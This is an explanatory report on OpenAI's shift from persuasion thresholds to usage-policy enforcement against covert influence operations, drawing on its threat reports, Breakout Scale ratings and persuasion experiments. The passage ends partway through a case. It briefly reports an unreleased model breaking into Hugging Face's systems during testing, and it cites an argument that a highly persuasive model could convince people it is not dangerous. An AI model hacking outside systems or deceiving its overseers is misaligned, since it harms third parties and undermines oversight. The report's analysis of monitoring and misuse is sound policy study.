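# OpenAI's reports on covert influence operations, and whether usage policy is enough to govern AI persuasion

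## How OpenAI moved persuasion from capability thresholds to usage policy

A covert influence operation is a deceptive attempt to sway public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. For example, a government or a hired marketing firm might run a few hundred social media accounts in the names of invented citizens, all arguing for the same cause. Some real people may hold the same opinions, but readers do not know who is paying for the posts. Operators did this work by hand long before chatbots existed. A language model, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, can write the posts, translate them and invent their supposed writers at very little cost.

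Before releasing such a model, a company can try to control the risk by measuring how persuasive the model is and comparing the result with a capability threshold. A model that reaches this level of measured ability requires set safeguards before release or during development. After release, the company can rely on a usage policy, which sets rules on what customers may do with the model, and enforce it through refusals, monitoring and account bans. A threshold can hold back a model that nobody has yet abused, whereas enforcement deals with particular customers and depends on the company noticing what they do.

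OpenAI had capability thresholds for persuasion from December 2023 until April 2025. Since then it has relied on its usage policy and enforcement. Whether that is enough depends largely on what misuse OpenAI has caught and missed, and it has published a good deal about the misuse it caught.

OpenAI began publishing reports on influence operations in May 2024. It published an update in February 2025, two months before it moved persuasion to usage policy, and has continued the series since. Its *Safety* news page includes a report from 8 October 2026 on "false front" operations.

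### The persuasion thresholds of 2023

The thresholds first appeared on 18 December 2023 in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which sets out the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what follows from the results. The first version had four categories: cybersecurity, weapons (chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological), model autonomy and persuasion. The persuasion category also included OpenAI's tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up secrets or access).

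OpenAI graded models' persuasive capability by comparing it with human work. Strong persuasion is rare among humans because it takes effort, such as a long conversation on a doorstep or a well-made podcast. A model that can match a given level of human persuasion makes everything up to that level nearly effortless to produce. So for each level, OpenAI asked what would happen if persuasion of that quality became easy to produce.

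| Level | What the model's content can match | OpenAI's reason for the level |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A poor article | Such articles are already everywhere and have little effect |
| Medium | Typical human writing, such as an op-ed in a reputable outlet, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | Similar to hiring a large, very cheap workforce of moderate skill |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
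| Critical | Nothing human: it could get "almost anyone" to act "on a belief that goes against their natural interest" | A weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

OpenAI did not explain what a country-wide change agent was, and it called its levels speculative, but it set definite rules for acting on them. It scored each model with and without safeguards. It would release a model only if the score with safeguards was Medium or lower, and would keep developing it only if that score was High or lower. OpenAI (2023) also planned to test versions specially trained for misuse, with no safeguards, and to repeat the tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled.

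In January 2025, OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, the safety-testing document released with the model, rated o3-mini Medium for persuasion before safeguards. Medium was the highest score that allowed release, so the persuasion rating did not block it. A large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce is roughly what an influence operation needs. Even under the 2023 rules, then, OpenAI relied on the usage policy to keep its models from being used as such a workforce, and the threshold guarded against stronger persuasive ability.

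### What OpenAI changed in April 2025

OpenAI published version 2 of the framework on 15 April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported the next day that the company would stop assessing models before release for the risk that they could persuade or manipulate people, and would instead address that risk through its terms of service and by monitoring use.

The new version came with an entry test for categories. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a capability becomes a "Tracked Category", with thresholds and regular tests, only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

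- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: there is a believable scenario in which the harm reaches the framework's definition of severe.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021 and without frontier AI.
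- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to put it right.

Harm counts as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI used the same dollar figure in 2023, alongside a vaguer reference to the severe harm or death of "many individuals", and still tracked persuasion. It has since added the requirement that every category pass all five criteria.

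OpenAI also dropped the Low and Medium levels, which it said had played no operational part. A model that reaches High in a Tracked Category needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The remaining Tracked Categories were biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A second list, the "Research Categories", covered capabilities that did not meet the criteria for tracking but could still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI promised to work out how these capabilities might cause harm and to develop rigorous tests for them. It moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to this second list and left persuasion off both lists.

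OpenAI's stated reason was that "Persuasion category risks do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but it did not say which criterion they failed. The same sentence mentions the definition of severe harm, so the criterion was most likely severity. A manipulated election need not injure anyone, and its cost in dollars is hard to estimate. In 2023, though, OpenAI's only reason for the High level had been an effect on elections. The company added that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". Its examples were its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, a coalition that sets standards for recording where digital content comes from, and its support for state legislation on the same subject in Florida and California.

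When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, its first models under version 2, it reported ratings in the three Tracked Categories and none for persuasion. The company had said it would keep studying its models' persuasive abilities, but the framework no longer contained a persuasion threshold that could delay a release.

### What took the place of the thresholds

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the company would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse, including detecting and disrupting influence operations.

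The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. The February 2025 version had a rule against helping with the targeted manipulation of political views. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists it among the platform rules, which outrank any developer or user instruction. By October 2025, OpenAI was also promising in its *Model Spec* (2025) not to allow the use of its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" or for eroding participation in civic processes. A year later, it reorganised the text around five values, one of them human agency, as it explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the "red line" principles, which include that promise, unchanged.

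Publishing a rule does not ensure that a model follows it. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers against the developers' own published rules. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 79% on average, but lower on some important rules, including the one on avoiding political manipulation. GPT-4.1 dates from the spring of 2025, around the time OpenAI began to rely on the Model Spec to address persuasion risk. The audit therefore shows a weakness at that time, but it is weak evidence about current models.

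OpenAI's current *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November 2026, prohibits customers from using the services "to manipulate or deceive people". It also prohibits "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities", the last of which covers efforts to keep people from voting. The policy does not list influence operations separately, but these clauses cover them, as do the bans on deceit, spam and impersonation. OpenAI says that it monitors use and that offenders may lose access but can appeal. It may also exempt certain partners from some restrictions, case by case. The latest revision dealt mainly with the training of rival models, the protection of minors, high-stakes decisions and national security work. OpenAI's summary of the changes does not mention politics.

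OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, a help page, defines "political campaigning" more narrowly than ordinary speech does, as producing or distributing campaign messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A candidate's staff may ask ChatGPT to summarise polls or help draft a speech that a person will deliver. They may not use it to produce campaign emails, run a chatbot for voters or work out which voter should get which message, and tailored messages are banned even if a human reviews them before they go out. The page also bans fake endorsements, fake comments and other "astroturfed" activity, meaning organised campaigning made to look like spontaneous public support. An open campaign can therefore break the rules through scale alone, and a covert one also breaks them through deception. OpenAI kept the ban on scaled campaign messages for the 2026 elections,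 and its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* confirms that political advertising also remains off its platform.

OpenAI had already moved control from before release to after it in 2022, for developers' applications. According to the policy's changelog, it stopped making developers wait for approval of their applications that October. Two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register the applications at all, and turned to a mix of automated and manual monitoring. Its 2025 change on persuasion followed the same pattern, applied to its own models.

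OpenAI's threat reports cover only its investigations, describing accounts that staff found and banned. They do not measure how faithfully the models follow the Model Spec or count how many ordinary campaigns break the rules on messaging. The reports are therefore evidence about only one part of the April 2025 arrangement, though it is the part that deals most directly with covert operations.

### Harmful manipulation under the Frontier Governance Framework

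New legal requirements brought persuasion back into OpenAI's formal risk documents. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices meet those requirements, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, the new document is OpenAI's published account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the EU's AI Act, it is the public summary of the company's safety and security arrangements.

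The threshold for harm is far lower than in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage or losses, in a single incident. Its four categories of "systemic" risk are cyber offence, weapons, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. This last category is the regulatory name for the one that includes influence operations and election interference. OpenAI describes it as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", and extends it to other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democratic processes.

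OpenAI sets out three capability tiers for each of the other categories, with examples, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It does neither for harmful manipulation. It calls its approach there "exploratory" and the field young, but that cannot fully explain the omission, because it also calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory and still wrote them. OpenAI says it reviews the tiers in each category to decide whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, but it has no tiers to review for harmful manipulation.

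OpenAI's reason is that safeguards around the model, such as watching how customers use it after release, suit many of these risks better than tests of the model beforehand. It says such safeguards are how risks like influence operations are "best addressed". A few pages later, it softens the wording to "may be best addressed". This is the clearest statement of OpenAI's position, and it differs from the company's argument in April 2025 that persuasion fell outside the framework's criteria, which is largely a matter of definition. Here OpenAI was claiming that one kind of control works better than another, and the record of its own investigations is relevant to that claim.

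### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, which gave it a chance to reconsider its approach to persuasion. It said that most of the framework dated from December 2023. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that two events led to the decision. OpenAI had concluded that its coming model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and during testing an unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The measures OpenAI announced were for containing and monitoring its own models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), which described the next version of the framework as still in preparation, does not mention persuasion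 either.

Astra shows how a capability threshold can affect a model's development. OpenAI paused work on the model when a Critical rating was still only possible. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first, and said the model required stronger safeguards. It linked to the April 2025 framework for the rules behind that decision, so that version was still in use.

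OpenAI's later posts did not change its treatment of persuasion. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was still "working on a framework" for safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence about the risk of a training run. No new Preparedness Framework appears among the safety posts that OpenAI listed from 7 October to 9 November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, has headings on sandboxing during research, testing and monitoring models in internal use, protection against misuse after release, and incident response, but not on persuasion. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the post extends monitoring to most internal and external uses of the models, which adds to the kind of control OpenAI already preferred for influence operations. As of December 2026, the April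 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework appears to be the latest in force. Persuasion remains outside it and has no threshold in either framework.

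## The arguments for enforcement and for a threshold

OpenAI's case for enforcement is spread across its threat reports, its two frameworks and its investigators' public remarks. At least one outsider has supported it. Critics of the April 2025 change replied mainly that they expect future models to be far more persuasive than the ones influence operations have used so far.

### The case for enforcement

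A fake citizen's post has no effect unless somebody reads it. OpenAI's first report on influence operations, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), made this point under the heading "Distribution matters". The five operations it described had posted on X, Telegram, Facebook and elsewhere, and none had found a substantial audience. Ben Nimmo, one of the company's investigators, said in comments KQED published at the time that AI gives operators more material and better translations, but that they struggle without a credible way to reach people. If that is right, a lack of eloquence was not holding the operators back, and a threshold for eloquence would do little to stop them.

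This argument is strong for posts and articles but weaker for conversation. OpenAI's 2023 definition of Critical persuasion included interactive content, and ChatGPT already has an enormous audience of its own. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, argued that a model at the Critical level could presumably convince the people who talk to it of almost anything, including that it is not dangerously persuasive. Banning customers does not help in that case, because the danger comes from the model itself or from whoever controls it.

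Another argument for enforcement is that a test before release can measure how persuasive a text is, but cannot show who will publish it or under what name. Nimmo and a colleague, Albert Zhang, said at a public OpenAI event in June 2026 that their team looks for deceptive behaviour and hidden coordination and does not try to suppress legitimate political debate. The same letter opposing a new data centre is ordinary politics if a resident signs it, but part of a covert operation if a foreign contractor posts it under an invented resident's name, so OpenAI has to look at the customer. This is probably why OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework that it prefers monitoring after release, although it does not explain the preference there. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, whom Goldman and Kahn quoted anonymously, also thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through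 the terms of service, and said the risk is difficult to evaluate before release.

But a test of hacking skill doesn't reveal a customer's intentions either, and OpenAI still has a threshold for cybersecurity. A threshold is meant to establish how much damage a malicious customer could do. That is harder to estimate for persuasion, because the damage depends on the audience, the timing and what the other side is saying. The objection is therefore strong against predicting harm, but much weaker against measuring persuasive ability, which several research groups now do.

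The anonymous researcher also called the risk more "amorphous and ambivalent" than help with a chemical attack or a cyberattack. Charities, doctors and teachers persuade people, and Goldman and Kahn mention research at Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. Safeguards strict enough to make a model unpersuasive would prevent these uses too. However, OpenAI tracks other capabilities that have good uses. According to its framework, biological capabilities can lead to discoveries and cures as well as weapons. Under the 2023 rules, ordinary persuasive writing was also never a reason to hold a model back.

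Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, told Fortune that OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion could be far more dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, or people living under authoritarian governments. Thresholds have the same problem, because a single score for average persuasiveness would not show a danger to one vulnerable group.

Finally, an influence campaign usually takes time to work. Journalists and platforms can expose it, and voters can change their minds again. The only technical reason Mowshowitz could find in OpenAI's rules for leaving persuasion out was the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. Mowshowitz agreed that such a framework has good reason to leave out harms people can deal with after they start. But people might be unable to stop harmful persuasion once it began, because it would have persuaded them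 not to try, and Mowshowitz thought this could happen well below the Critical level. Elections also have fixed dates, so voters who believe a false story in the last week may not see through it until after they have voted.

### The case for a threshold

OpenAI designed its 2023 thresholds partly for models that did not yet exist. The stated aim of that first framework was to test for "any possible worst-case scenarios" in each category. The early influence operations used much weaker models, so their small audiences are poor evidence about what a model at the High level could do. Mowshowitz argued that such a framework is meant to evaluate risks long before they become problems, and feared that OpenAI would now deal with persuasion too late. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI was treating the threat as "mundane and reversible", and that it might not stay that way. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the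 Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune that the change was a mistake "given the increasing persuasive power of LLMs" (large language models).

Defenders of enforcement can reply, correctly, that a brilliant post needs distribution as much as a dull one does. But people also share what convinces them, so better content may spread somewhat on its own. The later threat reports cover operations that had better models, so they are the place to look for how much difference this makes.

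Another argument for thresholds is that enforcement begins only after release, because investigators cannot find an abusive account until its operator has used it. A delay of a few weeks may matter little if a moderately persuasive model is producing comments that hardly anyone reads, but it could matter much more with a model at the old High level just before an election. OpenAI can answer that some of its controls work immediately. It said in its 2024 report that its models had repeatedly refused operators' requests, and that its AI tools had cut investigations from weeks or months to days. But refusals work only when the model recognises a bad request, and a covert operator can ask for the same letter as an honest resident.

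The critics' third concern was measurement. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune it would be "a troubling trend" if companies gave risks lower priority just as AI systems were getting closer to posing them. Some Members of the European Parliament similarly objected that a draft of the EU's code of practice made testing for disinformation risks voluntary. OpenAI promised to keep studying persuasion, but without published ratings, outsiders cannot easily tell from its safety documents whether a new model is more persuasive than the last. Academic researchers can fill part of the gap, but they usually test models that are already on the market, and companies do not have to act on their results.

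### Google DeepMind's combined approach

A company can use both enforcement and a threshold. When Mowshowitz criticised OpenAI in 2025, other leading laboratories' frameworks did not cover persuasion either. On 22 September 2025, Google DeepMind announced a capability threshold for harmful manipulation, which it calls a "Critical Capability Level", in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025).

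Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026 version) contains the current definition. A model reaches the level if, by interacting with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations that Google has identified. The change must also be reasonably likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

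Google tests a new frontier model for this ability before first releasing it outside the company. If the model has reached the level, staff must prepare a safety case, and an internal body must judge the remaining risk acceptable before release. Enforcement can help make the risk acceptable, since the possible safeguards include monitoring, account moderation and user verification. Google may revise the safeguards after learning how people use the model.

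Google still calls the manipulation level "exploratory" and says the research behind it is at an early stage. In April 2026 it added lower warning levels for weapons and for risks from AI research and misaligned models, but none for manipulation. It also accepts that harm from manipulation comes more slowly and that society can defend itself. OpenAI made similar points when it removed its threshold, but Google uses them only to argue against more expensive protection for the model's weights, the files someone would need to steal to run it.

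The arrangement has weaknesses. Google gives no figure for a "substantial" change in belief, and it can argue that its own release adds little risk because similar models with weaker protections are already on the market. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk considered the new version an improvement but found that it still relied on internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

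Google has at least shown that a developer can run such tests. A Google representative told Axios that the company had developed a new suite of evaluations (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) described a method in which researchers record volunteers' attitudes, randomly assign them to a group without AI or to one of two kinds of steering by a model, and then measure their attitudes and behaviour. The researchers assess whether manipulation works (efficacy) and how readily a model attempts it (propensity).

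### What experiments show about persuasive effect

Reach is the number of real people, communities or media outlets that an operation's content gets to. Persuasive effect is how much the content changes the views or actions of those who see it. Influence depends on both. An average shift of ten points among 1,000 readers is the same total shift as a tenth of a point among 100,000. Experiments can measure persuasive effect well because the researchers supply the audience.

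*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements before and after talking with a model that argued for a set position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation. A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 percentage points compared with the control group. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by AI, which suggests that the message alone moved opinion by about seven points. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

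One result supports regular testing. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 8.6 points, less than the version from 27 March 2025, although the researchers believed the two were the same size. The difference apparently came from further training after the main training run. The March version came less than three weeks before OpenAI dropped its persuasion category. An investigator looking for fake accounts would have had no particular reason to notice the increase in persuasiveness.

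Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and had a second model choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the small model's effect from about six points to nine, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. The result complicates both arguments, because anyone can download a small open model and run it privately, where OpenAI can neither apply a threshold nor ban an account. In this experiment, though, the second model was a specially trained GPT-4o, so the researchers still relied on an OpenAI model.

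In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change voters' views of real candidates. Before the 2024 presidential election, they randomly assigned 2,306 US citizens to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). Three rounds of messages raised support for the chatbot's candidate by two to three points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of this effect lasted a month (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025). Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris, which Bailey and Torres (2025) put at roughly four times the average effect of traditional political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020.

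David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect", though bigger than one would expect from campaign advertisements. The chatbots shifted candidates' ratings by about ten points in Canada and Poland, according to Brewminate, and had a double-digit effect in Massachusetts on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. The effect on views of Trump was perhaps smaller because most Americans already knew a lot about him.

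Two follow-ups in 2026 went beyond changes of opinion among ordinary participants. In one, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Talking to a model increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The best strategies for changing opinions differed from the best strategies for getting signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the most effective ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. A threshold test that measured only opinions could therefore miss a model's ability to mobilise supporters.

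*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. AI beat randomly recruited people by 8.2 points, elite competitive debaters by 4.6 and professional canvassers by 5.9. The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Much of AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and message length, it tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

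These results suggest that current models have passed at least part of OpenAI's old Medium level, which included matching the persuasiveness of a randomly chosen person in conversation. Nobody can say whether they have reached High, because OpenAI never defined the "country-wide change agent" used to describe that level. The same study also supports the argument that harm from persuasion can fade. When the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, though such a decline would come too late if the conversation took place the day before an election.

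None of these experiments shows that an influence operation could get people to talk to its chatbot. The British participants were paid, and those in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them. The researchers who found the largest effects mostly agree with Nimmo about distribution. In their petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle may be getting exposure or engagement. In the study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues note that online content varies far more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is. They also cite reports that covert operations have begun to use AI for two-way conversations with the public, so these experimental conditions are no longer entirely remote from practice.

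### Where the two sides part

The two sides disagree first about whether reach is the right measure. OpenAI rates operations on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories for how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Defenders of enforcement find a low rating reassuring because an operation without an audience cannot persuade anyone. Those who want a threshold worry about a rise in persuasive effect, which the scale does not measure.

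Even when an operation finds an audience, AI may have contributed little. In October 2026, OpenAI placed a Russian operation in Category 5, its highest rating so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used OpenAI's models to write internal reports, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use the models to create campaign content. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that much of what their front organisation published appeared to be original research by local employees, who did not know they were working for Russians. A persuasion threshold would have measured an ability that these operators seem to have used only occasionally.

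It is harder to judge from such cases whether enforcement catches enough operations, because OpenAI can report only the ones it finds. It is also unclear whether a threshold would have changed any of them. The 2023 rules would have affected them only if a model had scored too high for release and OpenAI had then delayed it or added safeguards that stopped the operators. o3-mini did not score that high, and models released since April 2025 have no published persuasion ratings.

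## How far the exposed operations reached

OpenAI has rated the reach of influence operations on the Breakout Scale since its first report in May 2024. Ben Nimmo devised the scale in 2020, before joining the company, and OpenAI (2026) lists Nimmo as Principal Investigator on its Intelligence and Investigations team. OpenAI therefore grades its cases with a tool one of its own investigators made, but the criteria are public, so anyone can dispute a rating.

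### How the Breakout Scale works

Researchers who expose an operation rarely know what its operators wanted to achieve, so they cannot easily judge whether it succeeded. Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, proposed looking at where the content had travelled, which researchers can observe as soon as they find it. The scale has six categories:

- Category 1: the content stays in one community on one platform.
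- Category 2: it spreads in one community across several platforms, or in several communities on one platform.
- Category 3: it reaches several communities on several platforms.
- Category 4: it leaves social media, and mainstream media amplify it.
- Category 5: a high-profile person, such as a celebrity or political candidate, amplifies it.
- Category 6: it triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

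OpenAI usually chooses Category 2 for operations that post on several platforms without real people picking up the content.

The categories do not measure how many people read an operation's content. One article in a regional newspaper can lift an operation to Category 4 even if hardly anyone reads it. The categories also do not measure persuasive effect, which Brookings, the think tank that published the scale, presents as a convenience because analysts can rate an operation without measuring changes in its targets' behaviour. But SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that a rigorous assessment has to compare what people did with what they would probably have done without the operation. OpenAI's ratings do not include this comparison.

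The scale also works badly for operations that do not need a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* cites an influence-for-hire service that the AI company Anthropic exposed in April 2025, which used fake personas to promote clients' political views. Anthropic said such cases called for measures of relationship building and community integration. A persona that spent months befriending twenty local activists might have a significant effect and still be rated Category 1.

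### The ratings from 2024 to 2026

These are OpenAI's ratings for a selection of the operations it has exposed.

| Date of report | Operation | Origin | Main use of OpenAI's models | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Bad Grammar | Russia | Comments for Telegram, computer code | 2 or lower |
| May 2024 | Doppelganger | Russia | Comments in five languages, translation | 2 or lower |
| May 2024 | Spamouflage | China | Posts, research, computer code | 2 or lower |
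| May 2024 | International Union of Virtual Media | Iran | Long articles for its own website | 2 or lower |
| May 2024 | Zero Zeno | Israel (a company) | Articles and comments | 2 or lower |
| October 2024 | Stop News | Russia | Articles, posts and images | 3, cut to 2 in October 2025 |
| June 2025 | Sneer Review | Probably China | Comments, internal reviews | Low 3, if engagement was real |
| June 2025 | High Five | Philippines | Short comments in bulk | 2 |
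| June 2025 | VAGue Focus | Probably China | Posts, profiles, translated messages | Low 2 (public part only) |
| February 2026 | Trolling Stone | Several countries | Articles and comments | Low 4 |
| February 2026 | No Bell | Probably Russia | Long articles, posts | Low 4 |
| February 2026 | Fish Food | Probably Russia | Posts in several languages | High 3 |
| June 2026 | Data Center Bandwagon | Probably China | Comments and images | No separate rating |
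| June 2026 | Tech and Tariffs | Probably China | Comments and cartoons | 1 |
| August 2026 | International Burke Institute | Russia | Promotional posts | Low 3 |
| October 2026 | Dark Clark | Russia | Internal reports | 5 |
| October 2026 | Bogus Bylines | Iran | Articles and pitches to editors; comments | 4 for articles, 2 for comments |

The operations that relied on fake social media accounts stayed in the lower half of the scale. High Five, which OpenAI linked to a marketing company, posted thousands of comments supporting President Marcos of the Philippines. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that most of the comments investigators found had no likes, replies or shares. The operators wrote several hundred of the roughly 23,000 comments on one news post.

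Sneer Review appeared to reach more people, and a typical tweet from its main account got around 10,000 views. But its operators had generated 220 comments for a TikTok video that displayed 199, so most of the visible discussion was probably their own. OpenAI said it would lower its rating of the operation if the likes and views also proved fake. Follower counts can also mislead. One VAGue Focus account had 17,000 followers, but somebody had created it under another name in 2014 and abandoned it after three days. OpenAI considered this typical of accounts that operators take over and reuse.

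Operations using newer models still reached few people. Two years after the first report, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) placed Tech and Tariffs in Category 1. It also found no meaningful breakout by Data Center Bandwagon, which tried to turn Americans against data centres by blaming them for higher electricity prices. Albert Zhang, one of the investigators, joked that a tweet with three views had probably been seen by Zhang, Nimmo and the operator. In February 2026, OpenAI reported on a Chinese effort with at least hundreds of workers and thousands of fake accounts, yet its videos attacking Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, had at most four views each on YouTube. Platforms may have helped limit that campaign's reach. By the operators' own count, platforms had removed almost 200 of its accounts within days.

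An existing audience made more difference. Fish Food supplied posts to Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, and to accounts with no declared connection to it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes one case in which an operator generated seven tweets from a single prompt, six of which investigators found on X. The most successful got over 150,000 views from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least successful got 57 views from an account with 827. OpenAI concluded that follower numbers probably mattered more than the use of AI. The comparison supports the importance of distribution, but it cannot show whether human writers would have done better or worse, because all six tweets were AI-generated.

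Fish Food nevertheless received a lower rating than Trolling Stone and No Bell, which had much smaller followings. Trolling Stone defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Its Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers, but regional Argentinian news sites published some of its articles. No Bell invented a "Dr Manuel Godsin" with a doctorate from the University of Bergen, and researchers found 53 articles under that name. His author photograph showed a St Petersburg law student. African news sites, including South Africa's *Sunday Independent*, published Godsin's work, which put No Bell in Category 4 even though its largest Facebook page had about 3,000 followers.

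### The revised rating for Stop News

OpenAI has corrected at least one rating. Stop News ran websites and social media accounts posing as news outlets in Africa and Britain, and appeared to be the work of a Russian marketing company. OpenAI put it in Category 3, largely because it seemed to have set up "information partnerships" with British websites. Outside researchers, including VIGINUM, the French agency that investigates foreign digital interference, later showed that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had used technical flaws in the sites to add content without the administrators' knowledge.

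OpenAI lowered the rating to Category 2 in *Operation “Stop News”* (2025). By then the operators were making more videos, with an AI-generated newsreader. Their YouTube channel had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had shared the videos further or that the media had cited them. The main X account for the African outlet had 172 followers.

OpenAI's original mistake was to treat the presence of content on a website as proof that the site's owners had accepted it. The same mistake could affect other ratings. OpenAI could not confirm how Trolling Stone's articles had reached the Argentinian sites. If an operator had paid for publication or exploited a technical flaw, Category 4 would overstate the interest of real journalists. OpenAI publicly corrected the original rating a year later, but it needed evidence from outsiders to do so.

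### An institute with few readers

The August 2026 case was more elaborate than most, but its rating was still modest. The International Burke Institute claimed to be an Israel-based community of experts that included Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. It published a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. OpenAI sampled 36 articles from the institute's website and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere, sometimes under the wrong author's name. The institute also presented an Australian professor of food chemistry as an expert on migration.

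According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the website's articles and replies inviting Substack users to follow the institute. ChatGPT did not write the articles themselves. Most posts had few views, while related Telegram channels generally had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category 3. It considered the institute more significant than the audience reached so far, because the operators could have built on it later.

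### Dark Clark and the school events in Peru

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two operations that hid behind invented professionals. The Russian one, Dark Clark, took its name from "Mia Clark", the supposed head of a research centre in Latin America. It aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. OpenAI gave it Category 5 after a campaign that began with a forged email in Peru and ended with a politician in Poland:

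1. In May 2026, by their own account, the operators wrote to schools from an address that appeared to belong to Lima's regional education authority. They told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews.
2. The operators reported that some schools had complied and sent back photographs. The Peruvian outlet *Extra* separately reported that one such event had taken place.
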